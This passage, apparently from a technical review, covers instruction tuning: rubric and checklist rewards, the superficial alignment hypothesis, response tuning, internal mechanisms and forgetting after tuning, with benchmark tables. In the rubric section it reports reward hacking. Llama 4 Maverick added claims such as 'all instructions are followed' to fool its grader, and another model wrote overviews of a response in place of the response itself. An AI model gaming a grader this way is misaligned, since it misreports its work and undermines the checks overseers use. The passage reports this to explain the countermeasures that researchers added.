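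Ouyang and colleagues tested whether the model had merely learned the tastes of its own labellers by hiring others who had produced no training data. The new labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original labellers did. In a related test, reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers whose data they were trained on, and 69.6% of those made by other labellers. The preferences carry over to similar contractors, but the new labellers came from the same two suppliers, so the result doesn't extend to the general public.

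### Written criteria as rewards

A reward model gives a response a single number without showing how the response earned it. Many developers now have a language model grade responses against a written list of criteria, called a rubric or checklist. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the idea to Constitutional AI, a method that applies one fixed set of principles to every task. Newer rubrics are specific to each prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), for example, has a model sort each prompt's criteria into essential, important, optional and common pitfalls.

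If a rubric has criteria $c_1, \dots, c_K$ with weights $w_k$, and $s$ is the grader's score on one criterion, then the reward, as *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) writes it, is

$$r(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares checklists directly with the older method. The researchers took 130,000 instructions from real conversations with chatbots. For each one, small models wrote responses of varying quality, and a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model listed the ways a response could fail, as weighted yes/no questions. The same model then graded pairs of new responses on every question, with help from small programs where code could check the answer. Finally, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these pairs using direct preference optimisation, which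 teaches a model to favour the better response without a reinforcement learning loop.

They also trained copies of the model on pairs chosen by two leading reward models, and by the 72-billion-parameter model without a checklist:

| Source of feedback | IFEval, whole prompts (strict) | FollowBench, all constraints met | InFoBench, requirements met | AlpacaEval, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5 | 71.4 | 78.1 | 36.2 |
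| Reward model (Skywork) | 68.0 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 41.5 |
| Reward model (ArmoRM) | 70.2 | 70.4 | 83.5 | 38.1 |
| Large model, no checklist | 68.9 | 70.3 | 76.1 | 33.4 |
| Large model with checklists | 72.6 | 75.3 | 84.1 | 37.1 |

The first three tests measure whether a response meets stated requirements, while AlpacaEval measures general preference, corrected for length. Skywork's feedback produced the most preferred model, but that model followed instructions less well than before on two of the three tests. Training a model to write responses that judges prefer can therefore make it worse at following instructions.

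The improvement seems to come from breaking the judgement into questions, because the same large model judged poorly without them. When it scored translations of a greeting into Spanish, it gave full marks to both a correct translation and a garbled mixture of languages. With a checklist, it gave the correct translation 95 and the garbled one 0.

However, checklists made almost no difference to the strict IFEval score. Checklist training raised the base model's FollowBench score from 38.8 to 51.7, but ordinary fine-tuning on conversations raised it to 55.8. Grading also took a lot of computation, about four days on eight high-end processors.

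### Training on expert rubrics

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, tried rubrics on a much larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Each expert wrote difficult prompts along with the criteria for judging the responses, so nobody had to guess what a stranger meant, as InstructGPT's labellers did. But experts can't write rubrics for a whole training set, so He and colleagues trained one copy of Maverick to write them and another to grade responses. This means that during training, a model still has to infer what the prompt's writer meant.

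One rubric from He and colleagues, for a request about hikes in the Ozarks, has seven criteria, including the number of hikes, their order and the format of the times. One response met six of them but failed the seventh because it put the trail names in bold without italicising and underlining them. Such a response gets 0 under the all-or-nothing reward they chose, whereas a fractional reward would give it 0.86.

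| Model | AdvancedIF | MultiChallenge | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 51.4 | 37.4 | 89.9 |
| After training with rubrics | 58.1 | 40.3 | 90.0 |

AdvancedIF is the researchers' own test, which counts a response as correct only if it meets every criterion. MultiChallenge is an independent test of long conversations, and the smaller gain there suggests that only part of the improvement transfers to other kinds of prompt. Training with the fractional reward gave a score of 53.6 on AdvancedIF. The all-or-nothing reward has a natural advantage on AdvancedIF because the test is scored the same way, but the fractional reward still did better on instructions carried over from earlier in a conversation (64.4 against 56.4).

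*Autorubric* (2026) reports a much smaller experiment with a 4-billion-parameter model and some of the same prompts. The model's average rubric score during training rose from 0.774 to 0.825 by the third pass through the data, then declined. On IFEval, its results held steady or improved for eight of nine types of instruction.

Models can learn to earn high rewards without following the instructions, which is known as reward hacking. In the early experiments, Maverick added remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, which misled the grader into giving high rewards. To prevent this, He and colleagues added two criteria to every rubric, one against such remarks and one against responses that break off. They report that this solved the problem, but they give examples rather than counts as evidence. The checklist researchers also added a general criterion after their model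 started to write overviews of a response instead of the response itself. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* notes that rubrics have become widespread, although few people have studied how well they resist reward hacking.

### Several kinds of feedback together

According to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), reinforcement learning with rubrics or automatically checkable rewards is now a standard stage of training. It mostly supplements human preferences rather than replacing them. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses rule-based checks (covered in a later section) for instruction following, a rubric for research reports, and a reward model for open-ended requests. The reward model is a language model that compares each response with a fixed reference and lowers the reward if the response is too long.

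NVIDIA still ends its main reinforcement learning with RLHF, and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) gives better instruction following as one of the reasons. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model judges pairs of responses, and the training data includes human preferences collected from a public chatbot comparison site. The developers ran this stage only with the model reasoning before it answered. Also training it to answer without reasoning slightly improved some benchmark scores, but damaged instruction following so much that the model couldn't fully recover its gains from earlier training on checkable rewards.

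## How much instruction following is already in the pretrained model

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", a stronger version of OpenAI's idea about unlocking abilities. The hypothesis is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training only teaches it which formats to use with people.

If this is right, a base model should need very little to become an assistant. Researchers have tested this by removing parts of instruction tuning in turn: most of the examples, then the training itself, then the instructions. How little the model needs depends on what counts as following an instruction. A model may recognise which task a prompt calls for without producing an answer, or produce a good answer that misses a stated requirement.

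### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on just 1,000 pairs of prompts and responses. They took 750 pairs from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, wrote 200 themselves, and took 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions. The prompts varied widely, but the responses all had the style of a helpful assistant. From Stack Exchange, for example, they kept only highly rated answers of 1,200 to 4,096 characters that weren't written in the first person.

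In a comparison on 300 prompts, people rated the response of the resulting model, LIMA, equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard, and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a copy of LLaMA tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

The researchers then read 50 of LIMA's responses themselves. They judged half excellent and found that six failed to meet the prompt's requirements. On 20 prompts unlike anything in the training data, four responses failed, a slightly higher rate, though the sample is very small.

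Tests on a smaller LLaMA suggested that the quality and variety of training examples matter more than their number. Training on 2,000 Stack Exchange examples, with their varied questions, gave better results than training on 2,000 wikiHow examples, which all have "how to" titles. Filtering out weak Stack Exchange answers raised the average helpfulness score by half a point on a six-point scale.

LIMA's thousand fine-tuning examples can't have taught it the facts it uses to plan a trip or speculate about alternate history. But they could have taught it how instructions relate to responses, because each example paired the two and the model trained on the set several times. LIMA is therefore better evidence that knowledge comes from pretraining than that instruction following does.

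### A prompt and no training

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) put the same text before every request, without changing the models' weights. The text described a helpful assistant and gave as few as three example requests with responses. On 1,000 instructions, with GPT-4 as the judge, the base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B matched or beat the tuned versions their developers had released.

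Each example response acknowledged the request, listed the details, and ended with a friendly summary. With plainer examples, the models' answers were often less appealing even when they contained no factual errors. Some of the method's success therefore comes from imitating the style of the assistants that judges prefer.

Lin and colleagues also measured how often a tuned model and its base version choose different words. They had Llama 2's chat version write a response and checked, at each token, what the base version would have written next given the same preceding text. The base model's first choice was the same token 77.7% of the time, and the chat model's token was among the base model's top three 92.2% of the time. The differences were mostly in words such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry". In one example, the key word of the answer, "Chihuahua", was also the base model's first choice.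 The two models' choices matched more often as a response went on.

This result is weaker support for the hypothesis than it seems, because when the base model predicted the twentieth token, it already had the first nineteen tokens of a good answer, which are excellent evidence about the task. The measurement shows that a base model can continue a good answer, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the model would have started one.

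Small differences also add up over a response. If the two models had an independent 77.7% chance of agreeing on each token, they would write the same first ten tokens only about 8% of the time. Similarly, Hewitt and colleagues argue that a weak chess program might agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, but working out which moves to change, and how, could be very complicated.

### Training on responses without instructions

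To test whether a model needs to see instructions during fine-tuning, Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Llama-2-7B on the LIMA data. One copy had ordinary instruction tuning. For the other, they kept the same loss but replaced every instruction with an empty string, a method they call response tuning. This copy was trained on 1,030 good responses without their instructions, so it could learn what responses look like in general but got no direct information about which response suits which instruction.

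When the researchers gave this model instructions anyway, it mostly followed them. Its length-corrected win rate against the instruction-tuned copy, using AlpacaEval's language-model judge, was 43.3%, compared with 2.4% for the base model. When they repeated the experiment with OLMo-7B, response tuning raised the win rate from 4.7% to 43.7%.

The models might have inferred the instructions from the responses, since just under 10% of the responses begin by rephrasing the question. But after the researchers removed most of this rephrasing, OLMo's win rate was still 43.3%. The markers for the two speakers were another possible clue, because they contain the words "user" and "assistant". With "A" and "B" instead, Llama's win rate was 41.8%.

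### Ranking a response without giving it

Response tuning could only work this well if the base model already linked instructions with suitable responses. Hewitt and colleagues tested for such a link by drawing random pairs of examples from Alpaca and checking whether

$$p(\text{response} \mid \text{instruction}) > p(\text{response}' \mid \text{instruction})$$

where response′ is a good response to a different instruction. A model that took no account of the instruction would pass half the time.

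| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 80.4% | 77.4% |
| OLMo-7B | 74.5% | 74.3% |

Instruction tuning didn't improve the ranking at all. A base model can pass this test and still fail to follow instructions because the test compares only two candidates, both of them responses. The model may consider some other kind of text far more likely than either. Take the request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, with invented probabilities for three continuations:

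| Continuation | Base model | After response tuning |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation of the moon landing | $10^{-40}$ | $10^{-25}$ |
| A recipe for tiramisu | $10^{-60}$ | $10^{-45}$ |
| Four more requests | $10^{-30}$ | $10^{-30}$ |

The base model passes because the explanation is much more likely than the recipe, but it writes four more requests instead of the explanation. If response tuning makes anything that reads like an assistant's response $10^{15}$ times as likely, the explanation and the recipe keep their order, but the explanation becomes more likely than the list of requests. In the task mixture described earlier, training on responses puts more weight on pages where a reply follows, and the base model's knowledge determines which reply it gives.

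The test is fairly easy, though. The rival response is usually about a different topic, so a model could often pass by matching topics. Giving a high probability to a text about volcanoes after a question about volcanoes doesn't show that a model follows instructions. A harder version would compare two responses on the same topic, one of which breaks a condition stated in the instruction. On the other hand, the test compares the probabilities of whole responses, which favours short ones, and this bias may explain some of the failures.

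### Training on one narrow task, and three rules

Response tuning still trains the model on good responses across many subjects. To test whether that variety was necessary, Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned models on instructions and responses for a single kind of task. For example, they trained the poetry model only on requests for a poem with a given title, each followed by the poem. They compared each model with one tuned on LIMA, which has a broad set of instructions.

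| Training | Examples | Win rate, Llama-2-7B | Win rate, OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Grade-school maths problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Short Python programs | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model trained only on recipes could still answer other kinds of questions. When asked how US states got their names, it listed states with explanations, and the only trace of its training was a hyphen in front of each item. The maths model used the style of its training data on very similar problems. On most other requests, it gave an ordinary answer followed by four hash signs and a number, the ending used in its training examples.

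Chess was the exception, since that model answered nearly everything with a chess game. The researchers speculate that this is partly because games open in so few ways that the model assigns very high probability to its first tokens. Narrow training did bring out general instruction following in the other four of the five cases, and the researchers advise developers to test a model tuned for one purpose as thoroughly as a general chatbot.

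They then did away with training and wrote three rules by hand. The rules give every possible next token $w$ a score, which they turn into a probability and multiply by the base model's own:

$$p_a(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\; p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding 4 to a token's score makes it about 55 times as likely relative to tokens whose scores stay the same. The rules are:

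- Raise the score for ending the response steadily as the response gets longer.
- Change the scores of 15 tokens by fixed amounts throughout. This mainly stops the model from copying formatting symbols, or from starting with words such as "I" and "We", which often led base models into mistaken refusals.
- Lower the score of every token that the response already contains.

With these rules, Llama-2-7B had a win rate of 24.4%, about the same as after the best narrow training. Removing only the first rule lowered the win rate to 10.4%, removing only the second lowered it to 16.3%, and removing only the third lowered it to 14.3%. The rules don't depend on what the instruction asks for, so any connection between the request and the answer has to come from the base model.

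The sample answers make the result look less impressive. The model explained kickball well. But when asked how the states got their names, it described the size and government of the United States, and when asked for actors who started on Broadway, it listed musicals and films. Both responses are on topic but don't answer the question. The researchers say that they didn't pick these samples to flatter the method, and that many of the model's other responses were more reasonable.

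### Response tuning on newer models

An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, independently tried response tuning on four newer models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They used the responses from Alpaca, Dolly and LIMA, and had three students rate answers to 805 instructions. The students found 5% of the untuned Llama-3.1-8B's answers acceptable, 97% after training on Alpaca's responses alone, and 99% after ordinary instruction tuning. Gemma-2-2B, the smallest model, did less well, reaching 81% with Dolly's responses, compared with 93% for instruction tuning.

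Fine-tuning can produce instruction following even when the training text isn't written as responses to instructions. An and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 news passages that GPT-4o had rewritten in a friendly, conversational tone, and the model then gave suitable answers to a wide range of instructions. They also removed the requests from the examples in Lin and colleagues' prompt, and base models scored about as well with only the responses as with the full prompt.

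Refusals are a more demanding test, because whether to refuse depends on what the user has asked. The researchers mixed 500 refusals into 1,000 ordinary responses, again without the requests, and measured how often the models then refused harmful requests. These are the averages over four test sets, with ordinary responses from Alpaca:

| Model | Trained on responses only | Trained on requests and responses |
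|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 88% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 91% |
| Mistral-7B | 49% | 89% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 45% | 90% |

An and colleagues describe the refusal rates as approaching those of normal tuning. That is fair for Gemma-2-9B but overstates the result for the other three models, which complied much more often than their instruction-tuned counterparts. The models had learned how to refuse and, to some extent, when, but models trained with the requests were much better at refusing when they should.

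### Reasons for doubt

The opponents in these comparisons were weak. A win rate of 24% means losing about three times out of four to a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on about a thousand examples. LIMA, with 65 billion parameters, was worse than GPT-4, now an old model, on 57% of prompts.

The judges were also fairly lenient. Hewitt and colleagues regard a win rate above roughly 10% as typical of models that give reasonable responses. The students in the other study could call an answer acceptable even if it missed minor requirements, although they rated most answers excellent.

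Larger and more specialised datasets still improve models. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports that Llama-3 8B did far better on maths when tuned on 1,000 maths examples than when tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and the same was true of questions that need several steps of reasoning. An assistant's style alone doesn't bring out everything a model can do. Hewitt and colleagues also note that the best-performing tuning sets tend to be large and to contain material that is probably rare in pretraining text, such as written-out chains of reasoning.

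These results would be less surprising if the base models had seen instruction data in pretraining, as some have. Llama 2's training data isn't public, so nobody outside Meta can rule this out. But OLMo's developers hadn't intentionally included any instruction data in the version that Hewitt and colleagues used, and it gained about as much from response tuning as Llama 2 did. Deliberate instruction data is therefore unlikely to explain the main result. Ordinary web pages with questions and answers could explain it, as the hypothesis would predict.

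### How much information tuning adds

Part of the dispute is about what "superficial" means. Some critics took the hypothesis to imply that a model's score should stop improving after a few examples, and found that it often doesn't. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replaced the word with a quantity, the length of the shortest program $P$ that reaches a score of $\delta$ on a task $T$ when it has access to the model's weights $\theta$:

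$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, all compressed, so LIMA's data and Lin and colleagues' prompt can be compared in bits. The hypothesis is that a pretrained model makes this program short for many difficult tasks. No one can compute the true minimum length, so the published figures are the lengths of the shortest programs the researchers found.

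Some of the programs were very short. One of 3,992 bits, or about 500 bytes, raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's score for English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4. Instruction following took more information. The pretrained model needed about 25 million bits (3 megabytes) to reach its best score on IFEval, a test whose constraints are checked by code, and 5 million bits to reach its best score in maths.

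Three megabytes is very little next to the terabytes of text used in pretraining, which supports the hypothesis. But adapting the base model sometimes achieved less than full post-training, the developers' whole sequence of tuning stages. Vergara-Browne and colleagues got an IFEval score of at most 49.6% from the base version of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, while the post-trained version scored 70.5%. Post-training had included data made for this kind of test, which may explain some of the difference.

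The researchers set no limit on how short a program must be under the new definition because they see no principled way to choose one, so on their account superficiality is a matter of degree.

### What tuning changes inside the model

If tuning mainly brings out existing abilities, the base model should already contain the parts of the network that produce those abilities. Many of these parts are attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another.

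*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared three base models with their tuned versions and looked for attention heads that represent the task in a prompt. The base models had these heads in largely the same places and with comparable effects, but had fewer of them for most tasks. Pandere and Ranka (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, examined what happens when a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned. In three model families, the heads that settled such conflicts overlapped by 60% to 82% between the base and tuned versions, and tuning mostly changed how strongly they acted. Tuning also made the models more likely to reject a brief false statement in the prompt, so it did not simply make them more compliant.

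Despite this continuity, tuning can also affect processing well before the output. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studied heads in Llama-3.1-8B that retrieve an opinion or an answer from the prompt. After tuning, the average effect of the strongest heads more than doubled in the early layers, from 0.051 to 0.116, but barely changed in the late layers, where it was about 0.12.

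Wu and colleagues (2023) found broader changes, in both attention and the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. According to the summary in *Automatic or Controlled?* (Ren and Wang, 2026), tuning adjusted attention heads to pick up relationships with the verbs in instructions, and shifted the knowledge in the feed-forward layers towards users' tasks.

Ren and Wang tested how models handle a repeated word. A model had to classify words as living or nonliving, and each test word came up four times, with 1 to 15 other words in between. In all seven base models, repetition made the correct answer much more likely, however many words intervened. In most of the tuned models, the benefit was smaller and shrank as more words intervened, and in two of them repetition ended up making the correct answer less likely.

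They then switched off the ten attention heads most closely associated with the effect. In the base version of Llama 3, the benefit fell from 6.89 to 2.62 (in units of log-probability), while in the tuned version it fell only from 2.05 to 1.97. Post-training had evidently changed how the model uses earlier text as well as its tone. But the experiment can't separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of preference training. The tuned models also received their prompts in a chat format, which may account for part of the difference, and classifying repeated words is quite different from following a user's request.

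A model can also recognise an instruction internally without acting on it. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, placed 20 different instructions before the same 100 queries and recorded the internal states of 17 tuned models. In the 14 smaller models, a simple classifier could identify the type of instruction from any layer, with 97.8% accuracy on average. Yet instructions to adopt a persona substantially changed the internal states in about 50% of layers, instructions about format in 45%, and instructions to stick to a subject in 26%. The study didn't include base models, so it doesn't show how much of this comes from tuning.

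Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared base and tuned versions of models and separated what a model represents from what it answers. One test used true and false statements, some containing a negation. A simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from every model's internal states whether negated statements were true. Several base models still answered badly, and post-training fixed their answers.

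When the models judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training instead made their answers worse on average, although their internal states again contained the information. In the two models whose developers had published versions from each stage, this change came from supervised fine-tuning and involved the early layers. Laubrock concludes that, for the representation of the text, the results largely agree with the superficial alignment hypothesis. But the change in how a model turns that representation into an answer is not superficial, because it starts early in the network and can make a judgement considerably better or worse.

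### Recognising, answering and meeting requirements

There is good evidence that pretraining teaches a model to recognise tasks, at least familiar ones. Models trained without any instructions still respond to the instruction they are given, and base models already contain the attention heads that represent tasks. This recognition can be imprecise, as when the model with three rules identified the right topic but not the question.

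Base models can produce answers but tend not to. Almost anything that makes answer-like text more probable will get them to answer, including a prompt, a few hundred poems or some rules about word frequencies. This part of the hypothesis has the strongest evidence, and it explains why a model that gives acceptable answers only 5% of the time can reach 97% without learning what any particular instruction means.

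Exact requirements are harder. An and colleagues measured the share of individual requirements that models met on 500 detailed instructions, using Alpaca as the training data:

| Model | Untuned | Trained on responses only | Trained on instructions and responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 69% | 77% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 28% | 74% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B | 34% | 71% | 75% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 21% | 60% | 68% |

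Response tuning alone produced 80% to 90% of the improvement, so even here much of the ability came from pretraining. The remaining gap matters more than it seems, because a user usually wants every requirement met. If a request has five requirements and the model meets each one independently 77% of the time, it meets all five 27% of the time. At 69% per requirement, it meets all five only 16% of the time.

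One request in this test was for five exam questions on thermodynamics, each followed by at least two keywords in brackets, separated by semicolons. The response-tuned Llama wrote suitable questions, but it put the keywords before them and used commas. The instruction-tuned version got both details right. The model had learned the physics and the form of an exam question in pretraining, but it needed training on pairs of instructions and responses to get these formatting details right.

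## What is lost when a broad model is tuned to follow instructions

Instruction tuning changes the parameters that hold what a model learned in pretraining, so it can damage abilities that nobody meant to change. Researchers call this forgetting, but the word can mislead. A model that answers a question wrongly after tuning may have lost the fact, or it may still have the fact but respond to the prompt differently.

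### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

Labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, but it did worse on some standard benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues use the term "alignment tax" for performance lost in making a model behave as people want. They point out that developers may not adopt a method that causes large losses.

To reduce the losses, they mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement learning and called the result PPO-ptx. The model learns to maximise

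$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\!\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{RL}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log \pi_{\text{RL}}(z)\big]$$

The first bracket is the objective given earlier, the reward minus a penalty (weighted by $\beta$) for drifting from the supervised model. The new term, weighted by $\gamma$, is the log-probability of a piece of pretraining text $z$, which is what pretraining maximises. With $\gamma = 0$, this is ordinary PPO.

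The drift penalty and the $\gamma$ term both limit how much tuning changes the model, but on different text. The drift penalty applies only to responses to customers' prompts, so if few customers ask for translations, the model can become much worse at translating with almost no increase in the penalty. Pretraining text covers a far wider range of material, which may be why mixing it in worked better than raising $\beta$.

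PPO-ptx reduced the drops in benchmark performance with little effect on labellers' preferences, and it even beat GPT-3 on the sentence-completion test HellaSwag. It still did worse than GPT-3 on translation and on two reading comprehension tests, DROP and SQuADv2. DROP requires reasoning about details in a passage, such as adding up numbers, and SQuADv2 includes questions that the passage doesn't answer.

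### Counting individual answers

An average score can hide forgetting, since a model that loses ten facts and gains ten others scores the same as before. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares a model's answers to the same multiple-choice questions before and after training. It counts a question as forgotten if the answer changes from right to wrong, and as a gain, or "backward transfer", if it changes from wrong to right.

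Some of these flips are just luck. Suppose a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among $k$ options. For every $k-1$ wrong guesses there is, on average, one lucky guess. If the model's accuracy is $a$ before training and $a'$ afterwards, lucky guesses before training make up $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of all items. Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of items that go from right to wrong by chance as

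$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a}{k-1}\,(1-a')$$

and subtract it from the observed share, replacing any negative result with zero.

If accuracy on a four-option test falls from 80% to 70% and no wrong answers become right, the raw loss is 10 points. Lucky guesses made up $0.2/3$, or 6.7%, of the items before training. Since 30% of answers are wrong afterwards, chance accounts for 30% of that 6.7%, or 2 points of the loss, which leaves an adjusted loss of 8 points. The paper's text gives about 6% for this example, which doesn't match its formula.

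The correction may be too small, because it assumes that a lucky guess is no more likely than any other right answer to turn out wrong later. If the model still has to guess afresh on those items, it will get three quarters of them wrong, which makes 5 points of chance flips rather than 2.

INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, gives a rough idea of how much noise is left. Harmon and colleagues think its additional training barely changed it, yet it had 1.3% adjusted forgetting and 1.4% gains. For a strong model of this size, a difference of about one point is therefore probably noise.

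### Losses by stage and subject

Harmon and colleagues evaluated almost 30 combinations of model and training on 12 benchmarks. The models reasoned step by step before answering, and base models usually also received a few examples to show them the answer format. These are some of the adjusted results, as percentages of all items:

| Training | Model | Forgotten | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining, on code | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 7.6 | 6.2 |
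| More pretraining, on maths | Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 12.9 | 6.3 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2 | 11.0 |
| Instruction tuning | Qwen2.5 32B | 6.7 | 8.2 |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 11.4 |
| Reasoning training of a base model | QwQ 32B | 5.4 | 10.3 |
| Reasoning training of a tuned model, little data | s1.1 32B | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Reasoning training of a tuned model, much data on code | Nemotron Code Reasoning 7B | 17.7 | 6.7 |

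Average accuracy can hide losses on individual questions. After correction for guessing, Llama 3.1 8B scored 54.5% before instruction tuning and 55.1% afterwards, even though more than a tenth of its answers had gone from right to wrong.

After instruction tuning, Llama 3.1 8B had its largest losses in the categories that Harmon and colleagues call culture (25.3% of items lost, 3.9% gained) and knowledge (20.6% lost, 10.8% gained). Tuning helped most in maths, where the model gained 19.3% of items and lost 7.3%. Qwen2.5 7B had a similar pattern.

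These categories are a poor basis for concluding that tuning makes models better at reasoning and worse at recalling facts. "Culture" consists of two tasks, one about sport and one about recommending films. "Knowledge" includes counting objects and a reading-comprehension test. Most questions on history, law, geography and politics are in another category, "liberal arts", where Llama 3.1 8B gained slightly more than it lost.

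Larger models generally forgot less. In the Qwen2.5-Coder series, the 3-billion-parameter model forgot 13.0% of items after instruction tuning, and the 32-billion-parameter model forgot 8.4%. Gains were also mostly smaller in the largest models, perhaps because they had less room to improve.

Earlier research had often found much worse forgetting. Harmon and colleagues cite a study by Luo and colleagues in which continual fine-tuning lowered scores on MMLU's exam questions by about 10%, and larger models forgot more. Harmon's group attributes the difference to the set-ups, since experiments on continual learning don't closely resemble how developers train their models.

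They also tested a remedy that takes little compute: averaging the model's parameters from before and after training. It helped one of three models slightly. For the other two, even a small share of the earlier parameters made the results worse, and one merged model often repeated words without giving an answer. These results don't rule out merging, because previous successful merges often combined eight or more models rather than two.

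### Knowledge that is lost and knowledge that no longer comes out

If a model's answer changes from right to wrong after tuning, that doesn't prove the model has lost the knowledge. Harmon and colleagues acknowledge this and summarise an earlier paper that makes the case more strongly, *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024). In it, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan argue that fine-tuning skews a model's implicit inference about the task instead of erasing its abilities.

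In the task mixture described earlier, erasing knowledge changes $p(y \mid x, t)$, which is how well the model does a given task. A shift in task inference changes only $p(t \mid x)$, the weight on each task.

Suppose a model gives a weight of 0.9 to answering a factual question in words, and is right 95% of the time when it does so. Its score is about 86%. Now suppose that training on code lowers this weight to 0.3, because the model tends to write a program instead, and that the scoring software can't find an answer in the program. The score falls to about 29%, although the model knows exactly as much as before. A prompt that moves the weight back to 0.9 would restore the whole score. (These figures are invented.)

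This suggests testing whether the ability returns when the prompt makes the task clearer. If it does, the loss was what researchers call spurious forgetting. The coding models that Harmon and colleagues examined come close to this case. With a chat-style prompt and no examples, the models appeared to have forgotten a great deal, because they often added code after their answers or mixed code into them. With a few examples in the prompt, they showed much less forgetting.

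Some of the large losses in the table probably have the same cause. The Nemotron code models often put their answers inside Python code, and related models gave a number even when the question asked for the letter of an option. Likewise, much of the improvement from instruction tuning probably comes from knowledge that the base model already had but gave only in response to a carefully written prompt.

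If a new prompt brings an answer back, the knowledge survived. It is hard to prove that knowledge has been erased, though, because a better prompt might still have worked. Nobody knows how many of the 8.2% of items that Qwen2.5 7B "forgot" were erased and how many could still be recovered.

The cause of a wrong answer to a plain question matters to developers, though not to the person who asked. If tuning has only changed which task the model infers, a prompt or a little more training may fix the problem, but a model that has lost a fact has to learn it again.

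### Base and tuned models on the same problems

Two comparisons from 2026 seem at first to show that tuned models are less capable than their base versions. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was correct. The problems included grade-school maths from GSM8K and clinical calculations from MedCalc.

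| Test | Llama 3 70B, base | Llama 3 70B, tuned | Kimi-K2, base | Kimi-K2, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, no examples | 90.8 | 58.2 | 98.9 | 67.7 |
| GSM8K, eight examples | 95.4 | 91.5 | 97.9 | 95.8 |
| MedCalc, no examples | 51.7 | 44.9 | 76.2 | 70.1 |

The second row shows that adding eight examples to the prompt raised the tuned Llama's score by 33 points, and those examples can hardly have taught it arithmetic. The tuned models could evidently do nearly all of these problems, so most of the apparent loss in the first row came from something about the prompt without examples.

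The comparison also favoured the base models. Munjal and colleagues made each base model attempt start with a different likely first token, while the tuned models used ordinary random sampling. Forcing variety helps when one correct attempt out of 20 is enough. The researchers say they wanted to find out whether base models could compete when paired with a stronger sampling method, and they left testing both with identical methods to future work.

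Scoring affects the results too. On another maths test, Math-500, the base version of Qwen3-14B beat the tuned version by 10.8 points with one grading program and by 0.8 with another. Tuning helped some small models on that test, raising the score of a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters from 29.0% to 67.2%.

This is decent evidence that large base models can already solve many of these problems, but only weak evidence that tuning removes that ability. Someone who asks a question once also doesn't get the best of 20 answers.

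The other comparison concerns how far models rely on information in the prompt. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, put false statements before questions the models could already answer correctly. For example, they stated that London is the capital of France, then asked whether London is the capital and, separately, whether Paris is. A model followed the prompt if it answered yes to London and no to Paris, and followed its own knowledge if it did the reverse. The measure was the number of cases where the model followed the prompt, divided by the number where it followed either.

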